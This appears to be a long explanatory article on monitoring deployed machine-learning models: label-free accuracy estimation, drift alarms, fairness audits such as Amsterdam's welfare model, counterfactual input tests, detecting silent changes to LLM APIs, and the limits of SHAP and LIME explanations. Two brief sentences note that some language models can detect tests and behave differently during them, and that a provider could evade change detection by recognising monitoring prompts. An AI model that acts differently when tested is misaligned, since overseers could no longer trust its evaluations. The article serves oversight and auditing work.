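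| Patients per 1,000 | Reference month | Now, if outbreak | Now, if new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and flu | 90 | 450 | 183 |
| Fever, no flu (model wrong) | 180 | 100 | 367 |
| Flu, no fever (model wrong) | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Neither | 720 | 400 | 444 |
| Error rate | 19% | 15% | 37% |

The model's inputs and outputs are identical in both scenarios, but it has become more accurate in one and about half as reliable in the other. An analyst can choose the right calculation if she knows that a clinic has opened, but she has to learn that from a source other than the log.

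ATC has its own assumption, which is harder to check. Garg and colleagues studied a simple case with two inputs, one that always indicates the right category and one that is only correlated with it. If only the strength of that correlation changes, ATC gives the correct error rate. If the values of the reliable input become less extreme, ATC can overestimate accuracy. Such estimates can therefore still be useful despite the theorem, but a good record on past changes is evidence only about changes of the same kind. A dashboard that displays "estimated accuracy: 92 percent" should also state the assumption behind it.

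### Monitoring by disagreement

Models that fit the same training data equally well tend to agree on familiar cases. They disagree more on cases where the training data did not determine the answer, and a model is also more likely to be wrong on these cases. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement in a method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). D3M raises an alarm when a model has probably got worse, but it does not estimate the error rate.

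The developers train the model with a special last layer that returns a range of plausible scores for each case. Random draws from that range act as slightly different versions of the model. The developers then take a batch of, say, 50 reference cases and calculate how often each version disagrees with the main model. They record the highest disagreement rate and repeat this for many batches. In live use, the monitor makes the same calculation for each new batch. If the highest disagreement rate was below 14 percent in nine out of ten reference batches, a rate of 22 percent in a new batch triggers an alarm.

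Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M with two categories. Their proof counts a change in the inputs as harmless if no equally good version of the model disagrees with it more than before. When a change is harmless, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, here 10 percent, and the excess shrinks exponentially as the training data grows. When a change is harmful and raises the highest disagreement rate, the method detects it reliably if the batch is large enough. But a harmful change may not raise that rate, and then the method detects it hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many cases are collected. The researchers recommend starting with an accurate model, which makes this less likely.

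The link between disagreement and actual errors also requires that the correct answer for each input stay the same. D3M would miss the lender's reorganisation, because every version of the model learned the old routing and would send the fee disputes to the same wrong team.

The team measured how often each method raised an alarm on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data. Detectron, the older method which raised many false alarms in the tests by Amoukou and colleagues, was the closest competitor.

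| Cases per batch | Heart disease: D3M / Detectron | Everyday images: D3M / Detectron | Tissue slides: D3M / Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% / 24% | 40% / 37% | 89% / 97% |
| 20 | 25% / 57% | 45% / 54% | 93% / 100% |
| 50 | 69% / 82% | 74% / 83% | 99% / 96% |

D3M detected nearly all of the changes in the tissue slides, which came from different hospitals. Its results on heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this variation and say the method needs careful tuning. An unsuitable setting can make it raise an alarm for every batch, including harmless ones.

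The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the change. This is evidence that D3M can tell harmless changes from harmful ones, at least when the harm comes from unfamiliar inputs.

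Detectron requires the original training data and further training during live use. D3M requires neither, but someone has to build its special layer into the model beforehand. The lender receives only scores from its vendor, so it could not set up D3M itself.

### Labelling a small sample

Dolin and colleagues argue for collecting some true labels and using them in statistical tests. They describe one test for whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerable amount since the model's release, and another for whether it is now below a fixed minimum. In both, the organisation sets the limit in advance, based on how much deterioration would matter in practice, and controls the probability of a false alarm.

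This works well for the lender's routing model, because an employee can read a message and decide where it should have gone. Suppose the lender tolerates an error rate of up to 11 percent. Each month an employee checks 200 random messages, and 31 or more errors trigger an alarm. If the true rate is exactly 11 percent, the alarm goes off about 3 percent of the time. In the month after the reorganisation, when the true rate is 20 percent, the chance of an alarm is about 95 percent. The test requires no assumption about what changed, as long as the employee knows the new rules.

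A sample of 200 is too small to detect modest changes reliably. If the error rate had risen to 13 percent, the alarm would sound only about one time in six. A random sample can also miss a problem that affects a small group of customers. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose an additional test of whether errors have moved to different kinds of cases. This test can detect a local failure even if average accuracy is stable.

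They also recommend choosing which cases to label, for example by favouring those the model predicts with low confidence. A sample chosen this way needs a test designed for it. If the lender checked only the messages with the lowest confidence scores and treated them as typical, it would overestimate the error rate.

Mansouri shows that the cases a model is least sure about are not always the most informative to label. If a model gives a borrower a 50 percent chance of default, the squared loss is 0.25 whether she defaults or repays, so her label would add nothing about the loss. At 95 percent, the loss is 0.0025 if she defaults and 0.9025 if she repays. In a test on loans with known outcomes, Mansouri hid some of the labels and then recovered about 16 percent of them, choosing those that could change the result most. This removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty that the missing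 labels caused about the model's largest losses, compared with 16 percent when the same number of labels were recovered at random.

However, checking cannot produce a label for a refused loan. To get one, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of applicants below its cut-off, wait for the outcomes, and accept the losses. Mansouri's alternative is to calculate a range by limiting how much the hidden outcomes may differ from the observed ones. For example, 10 percent of observed borrowers with certain characteristics might default. If the odds of default for similar people without labels are between half and twice as high, their default rate lies between about 5 and 18 percent.

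In the same kind of test, Mansouri compared pairs of models by assuming that hidden and observed outcomes were alike, which put 16 of 120 pairs in the wrong order. With a limit that matched the true difference, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided. The method needs some observed outcomes for every kind of applicant, so it does not work for kinds the lender always refuses.

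Even where outcomes are available, organisations often fail to check them. According to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis model from the software company Epic that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its alerts with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians had not noticed this in routine use because they see alerts one patient at a time.

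### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Complete and timely labels can still mislead if they record the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The model predicted the cost of each patient's care, and health systems treated a high prediction as a sign of serious illness.

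In data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

An accuracy panel that compared predicted with actual costs could have shown excellent results, because both reflected the lower spending on Black patients. Better estimates or faster labels would not have revealed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which the model had not been trained to predict. They suggest that convenient and seemingly effective substitutes for the true outcome may cause bias in many other settings.

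The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the new target reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

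## Comparing groups and testing the model with altered inputs

Researchers discovered the racial bias in the health-cost model by comparing groups of patients. A dashboard can make comparisons like this every month to show which groups fare worse. It can also report experiments in which an analyst changes one input, reruns the case and checks whether the output changes. These experiments provide the strongest evidence an overseer can get about why the model produced an output without seeing inside it.

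### Approval and error rates by group

The simplest indicator is each group's approval rate. Suppose the lender approves 64 percent of applicants in group A and 52 percent in group B. The 12-point gap shows a disparity but not its cause. The model may approve 80 percent of high earners and 40 percent of low earners in both groups, with high earners making up 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. Or the groups may have the same incomes, and the model may give lower scores to applicants from the postcodes where most of group B lives. An analyst can distinguish these explanations by comparing applicants with similar incomes, but any remaining gap could still come from something the lender has not recorded.

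How much a disparity matters legally depends on the state and the type of loan. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates US consumer lending, amended its equal-credit rules (*12 CFR Part 1002*) to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for a neutral practice merely because it affects groups unequally. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) notes that such liability continues under the Fair Housing Act for home loans, and under some state laws.

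Calculating error rates by group requires both labels and data on group membership. Amsterdam had both for Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city gave counts of correct and incorrect flags to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which calculated four measures for the first version of the model. A flag counted as wrong if the application did not warrant investigation.

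| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False-positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The measures conflict because the figures imply that about 47 percent of Dutch applications were labelled as warranting investigation, compared with 60 percent of the others. Suppose a model caught 60 percent of those applications in each group and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest. Its flags would be wrong 36 percent of the time for Dutch applicants and 25 percent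 of the time for non-Dutch applicants. An imperfect model cannot equalise all these measures when the groups differ in this way, so the choice of measure is a policy decision. The labels may also be biased, because they came from caseworkers' judgements.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam chose the false-positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose calculations people can follow. The city still needed group comparisons to find bias, because those calculations do not show how the inputs are distributed among groups.

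Developers trained Amsterdam's welfare model on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that it was 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

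To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training cases. For example, among applications that had warranted investigation, those from people with non-Western nationalities now counted for less. This removed most of the nationality gap on the test data. The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

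In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city ended the pilot that November.

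The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to the project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The size of the pilot makes an inconclusive result plausible. If it had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The pilot therefore gives good reason to doubt that the correction worked, but weaker evidence that the model had acquired a lasting bias in the other direction.

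### Small groups and missing group data

The problem gets worse as groups get smaller. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates a vendor's early-warning system on test data that included 42 people of unknown gender. The system caught 67 percent of the cases it should have in this group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 44 to 88 percent, so it might miss more than half of such cases or only about one in eight.

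A pass-or-fail indicator hides this uncertainty. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), researchers ran the same models with different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision, and checked whether gaps between groups stayed within a limit of five percentage points. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the gap's confidence interval included the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group too small to assess as unresolved instead of fair, and reporting its size, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the sample could have detected.

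Many organisations do not know which groups people belong to. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics. Asking people to volunteer the information gives a biased sample, because some have good reason not to disclose details such as their sexual orientation. A new article of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by letting organisations process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

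Another option is to infer the trait. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from their names and locations to look for disparities in car loans. Errors in such estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 64 percent of group A and 52 percent of group B, but 5 percent of the people labeled A belong to B, and 20 percent of those labeled B belong to A. If these mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are 63.4 and 54.4 percent, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 9. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds the same kind of shrinkage in regression analyses, even when the method labels most people correctly.

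### Changing one input and holding the rest fixed

When outcome statistics cannot confirm or rule out a suspicion, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends evidence about the decision procedure itself, including which features it uses. An overseer of a black-box model can get some of this evidence by running experiments.

The method comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies it to language models. For each of 6,007 real US job postings, the researchers created four pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education, employment history, age and gender but different names. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) alters real CVs by stating a trait such as ethnicity at the top or by changing only the name. The scores of all competing candidates stay fixed,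 so any change in a candidate's rank comes from the altered CV.

The lender can do the same with its vendor's model. It takes a random sample of 1,000 recent applications, replaces each postcode with one from another district, leaves everything else unchanged and has the model score them again. The decision changes in 40 cases, or 4 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points.

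The margin applies to the estimate for all applications. For the 40 cases themselves there is no such uncertainty, provided that the model always returns the same score for the same input. Nothing else differed, so the postcode decided between approval and refusal. The lender can also test a single case. If the applicant who scored 580 would have scored 610 with a different postcode, her refusal depended on where she lives. Neither drift alarms nor accuracy estimates can establish that, and the lender does not need to know her ethnicity or anyone else's. (Feature attributions, which divide a score among all of its inputs, are a related technique with problems of their own.)

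The 4 percent figure leaves out several things the lender should record:

- The direction of the flips. If 35 applicants lost their approval and five gained one, the approval rate fell by 3 points. If 20 went each way, it did not move at all.
- Changes in the score. An applicant who drops from 720 to 640 is still above the cut-off, but the postcode clearly matters to the model.
- The replacement postcode. Moving everyone to a wealthy district may flip different decisions from moving everyone to a poor one.

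Zero flips would not prove that the model ignores location. It may get the same information from another input that the test left unchanged, such as the branch where the customer applied.

### Unrealistic cases and correlated inputs

Changing one input can create an impossible case. If an analyst changes an applicant's age from 52 to 22 but leaves 30 years of employment on the form, the model has to score someone who has worked for longer than they have been alive. The model learned nothing about such people in training, so its score may reveal little about how it treats real 22-year-olds. Analysts can reduce the problem by using only values that occur among otherwise similar applicants, though this leaves fewer cases to test.

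Tests with altered inputs are harder to interpret when the inputs normally change together. A person who moves to another district usually pays a different rent and may have a different commute. Suppose that changing only the postcode flips 4 percent of decisions, while changing postcode, rent and commute together flips 11 percent. The lower figure measures the effect of the postcode field, and the higher one is closer to the effect of living somewhere else.

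*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) makes such joint changes using a causal model, a set of assumptions about which characteristics influence which others. If gender affects income in the causal model, changing an applicant's gender also changes her income. The method then compares decisions on people similar to the original applicant with decisions on people similar to the altered one. The result depends on the causal model, which people may dispute. A lender could argue that low income is a legitimate reason for refusal whatever its cause, and an applicant could reply that her income is lower because of discrimination.

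### When the same question gets different answers

Paired tests of language models have to allow for random variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why identical requests can produce different answers. Models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and their internal calculations also vary slightly with the hardware and with other customers' requests the server processes at the same time. Users can often switch off the random choice of tokens, but not the variation in the calculations.

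If the lender's agent waives the fee in half of its runs on a borderline complaint, two runs on the same message will disagree half the time. An analyst who changed the customer's name and ran each version once could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the name. She should run both versions repeatedly. If the agent waives the fee in 14 of 20 runs with one name and 6 of 20 with the other, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in 40. With five runs each, four waivers for one name and two for the other would be very weak evidence of an effect.

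When testing many cases, she can also rerun the unaltered messages as a baseline. If 3 percent of decisions change when the message stays the same and 7 percent change when the name is different, only the extra 4 percentage points are evidence that the name matters.

### Detecting a silent change of model

The postcode result applies only to the version of the model that the lender tested, and the vendor may replace that version without saying so. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to language models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for successive versions since May 2024. None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model they are using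 is the one covered by the company's published safety evaluations. A provider can also change behaviour without changing the model, for instance by editing the standing instructions sent with every request.

Changes are easy to detect in a scoring model that always gives the same answer to the same input. The lender stores 200 applications with their scores and resubmits them every night, and any difference in the scores means that something has changed. For systems that choose among a few actions, *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking the share of fixed test cases in which the action differs between versions. This would reveal that the lender's agent had begun to refuse waivers it used to grant, but not that its refusal letters now gave wrong reasons.

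Comparing free-text answers requires a statistical test, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The user sends 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on her own computer or the same service at an earlier date. She then sends the same prompts to the current service. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where their tokens or characters match. The test combines these similarities into a maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that some drift monitors also use.

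If the model has not changed, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, the user pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, she concludes that the model has changed.

In simulations, the test detected altered models at a median rate of 77.4 percent. The alterations included watermarking the text and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The mildest quantization was much harder to detect. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from the published model's, some by more than a completely different model's would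 have. However, the size of the difference was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on coding tasks, so a detected change is not necessarily harmful.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Newer tests are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. These vary a little between requests, but their averages shift when the model changes. The team compared methods on 290 slightly altered models using AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 0.670 and $146 for Model Equality Testing.

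Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. With deliberate randomness switched off, a model nearly always gives the same first token to a given prompt. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied and the answer alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make one of the answers disappear. The researchers find these prompts by sending thousands of short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. They found at least one such prompt for 78 percent of 131 services. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the user cannot see the first token.

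Neither test is designed for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to give each answer. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the measurements for all answers together, so she corrects for that shift before counting the answers that are still highly unusual. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When one request in ten was diverted and each audit used 200 requests, two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, detected nothing under the same limits on false alarms. API-TAIL also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

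| Method | What the user needs | Detection in its developers' tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted reference | Median 77% for altered models | Under $1 per audit |
| Tracking token probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | AUC 0.915 for small changes | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Tracking near-tied prompts | First token of each answer | AUC 0.90 for small changes | $2.20 a year, hourly |
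| *API-TAIL* | A copy of the advertised model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of requests diverted | Under $0.16 per audit |

The detection figures can't be used to rank the methods because the developers used different models and alterations. Results from live services are also hard to confirm. Tracking token probabilities on 189 services for more than four months found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Tracking near-tied prompts on 53 services for 23 days found eight lasting changes. A public change log confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

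These tests do not identify what changed, because a new model, an edited instruction or different hardware can all trigger an alarm. An alarm would give the lender a reason to repeat its accuracy checks and its postcode test on the current version. A provider could also evade detection by recognising the monitoring prompts and answering them as before.

### Traits and combinations that nobody tested

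Amsterdam checked its welfare model for bias by age, gender, nationality and other traits, but not for bias against applicants with children. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city on the project, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

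Experiments with altered inputs have the same limit. An application form with 20 fields has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A model that penalises certain postcodes only for self-employed applicants under 25 would pass the lender's test if the sample contained no such applicants. The lender would have to suspect this combination or find it through a much larger search. For an agent that reads free text, no list of possible changes is complete, and some language models can detect tests and behave differently during them. Researchers disagree about how much assurance can come from testing a model from outside.

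## Showing which inputs drove a decision

Many dashboards have an explanation panel that divides a single score among the model's inputs. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data-protection law, includes such a panel for an applicant who was refused credit. The average score for "good credit" is 0.7, and this applicant's is 0.32. Coloured bars show how much each input raised or lowered the score in moving from 0.7 to 0.32.

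Each bar shows a feature attribution, which is an input's contribution to one output relative to a chosen baseline. To calculate it, the software sends the model altered versions of the case and compares the scores. Like the lender's postcode test, this requires only querying the model. The panel therefore summarises how the model responds to different inputs and doesn't show how the model calculates its scores.

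### Shapley values

A widely used method, SHAP, relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. The contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The set S contains |S| inputs, and v(S) is the score when those inputs have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values. If we switch the inputs one by one from their baseline values to the applicant's, φᵢ is the average change in the score when i switches, over all possible orders.

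Suppose a model uses only income and postcode. The baseline score is 50. With the applicant's income alone the score is 60, with her postcode alone it is 40, and with both it is 55.

| Order of switching | Change from income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 50 to 60: +10 | 60 to 55: −5 |
| Postcode, then income | 40 to 55: +15 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| Average | +12.5 | −7.5 |

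The contributions add up to 5, the difference between her score and the baseline. But −7.5 is an average, and no single change has that effect. If she kept her income but had the baseline postcode, her score would rise by 5 points, from 55 to 60.

With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so the software usually tests a sample. It also has to fill in the inputs outside S. SHAP normally uses values from a background set of other people's records and averages the results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical setting of 100 background records and 1,024 combinations, or about 100,000 model calls per applicant. Explaining 9,000 credit cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, the lender's 3,300 daily applications would take about nine hours.

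*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates a theorem that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the output. The theorem applies once someone has chosen v, including how to fill in the missing inputs, but it does not establish which choice is right.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, another popular method, generates many slightly altered versions of a case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. This formula, called a local surrogate, approximates the model near that case. Its coefficients might show that each extra €100 of monthly income adds about four points for applicants like this one. The formula may fit badly if the model's score jumps at certain thresholds.

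A counterfactual explanation is a change that would reverse the decision, such as "the lender would have approved you with a monthly income of €2,400 instead of €2,100". Ideally it is the smallest such change, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the search programs used in practice do not guarantee this. So the applicant learns one way to get approved, but there may be an easier one.

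### Attribution drift as an alarm

A dashboard can also track attributions over time. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* ranks the inputs by their attributions in live data and compares the order with that in the training data. For each input, it divides the training attribution by log₂(live rank + 1). The score is the sum of these results divided by the same sum for the training order, so an unchanged order gives 1. Suppose income, debt and postcode had training attributions of 12, 6 and 3. If debt and postcode swap places, the score falls to 0.98. If postcode moves to the top, it falls to 0.79. If postcode's attribution grows from 3 to 5 in live data but the order stays the same, the score remains 1.

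*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish attributions on new data from those on reference data. If the classifier can tell them apart, that is a sign of drift. One advantage over ordinary drift tests is that a change in an input the model ignores cannot trigger the alarm, because that input has a Shapley value of zero.

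Amazon's engineers present attribution drift as a possible early sign of falling accuracy, but attributions depend only on the inputs and the model. Like input statistics, they therefore cannot reveal pure concept drift. If the vendor has not changed the model, attribution drift shows only that the mix of applicants has changed.

Averages can also hide interactions between inputs, so *FMMO* (2026) adds a global surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box across all cases. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) tests whether a shifted input explains a loss of accuracy by shifting it back and checking whether accuracy recovers.

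### The baseline can change the main reason

US rules on credit refusals accept two comparison groups for choosing which reasons to give. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, a lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The two can lead to different answers, as in this invented scorecard:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above pass mark | Average of all applicants |
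|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| Credit history | 12 | 15 | 24 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on income (by 7 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on credit history (by 12 points) when compared with everyone. Both answers are correct, so a dashboard panel should state which baseline it uses.

With SHAP, the reasons can also change when the software draws a new background sample. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant whose three main reasons in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and application gave savings, current account status and credit history. With one type of neural network on 45,000 credit records, two runs disagreed about the most important input in 43 percent of comparisons, but on two smaller datasets the top input kept its place in 96 to 97 percent of runs. Grouping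 the background records into clusters made the reasons more stable, but they often differed from those based on the full data, so stable reasons are not necessarily the right ones.

### Correlated inputs and interchangeable models

Filling in inputs from other people's records can create impossible cases, just as changing a single input can, and the attributions partly reflect how the model scores those cases. Günther and colleagues analyse an extreme situation in which two inputs are always equal. For a class of simple models, SHAP values then give no information about how the model treats real cases, because changing only its answers for impossible cases can produce almost any attributions.

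When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this to prove that no method can rank inputs in a way that is faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If one model relies more on income and another more on rent, a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them, so it is not stable. Averaging attributions over many models credits both inputs about equally, so it no longer ranks one above the other. The average may help a developer, but it does not tell a refused applicant which input mattered more to the model that scored her.

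*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets. In more than a third of cases, identical predictions from different models were attributed to different inputs, with systematic differences between tree-based and linear models. Both attributions can be accurate because they describe different models. A vendor's update could therefore change the reasons for the lender's refusals without changing any decisions.

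### Methods that disagree about one model

Attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 said they had often encountered disagreements. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one showing that a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal and the other that it counted against it.

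The team then compared six methods using measures such as the share of top inputs two methods have in common and whether those inputs have the same rank and sign. On data with seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news text, where most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

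Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree more, but agreement alone does not establish that an explanation is accurate.

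Tests of an explanation's accuracy can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An explanation is sufficient if the inputs it names support the decision on their own, and comprehensive if removing those inputs weakens the decision. Suppose a model refuses anyone who is bankrupt or unemployed, and an applicant is both. The explanation "bankruptcy" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the model would still refuse her if she were not bankrupt. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

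### What the impossibility theorems prove

A negative attribution is not, in general, a reliable reason to change that input, although many people read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case.

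A second version of the two-input model illustrates the problem:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 50 | 50 |
| Applicant's income only | 60 | 50 |
| Applicant's postcode only | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 55 | 55 |
| Attribution of income | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| Attribution of postcode | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Effect of changing to the baseline postcode | +5 | −5 |

An applicant would see the same panel in both cases, but moving to the baseline postcode would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second.

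Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who uses an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with income near the applicant's value and one that falls. They prove that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability of recognising that a score rises, taken over all models in which it does. Sensitivity is the same measure for falling scores. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions, which neural networks can represent. Whatever the model does near the applicant, changing its scores further away, where the baseline lies, can give the attribution any chosen value.

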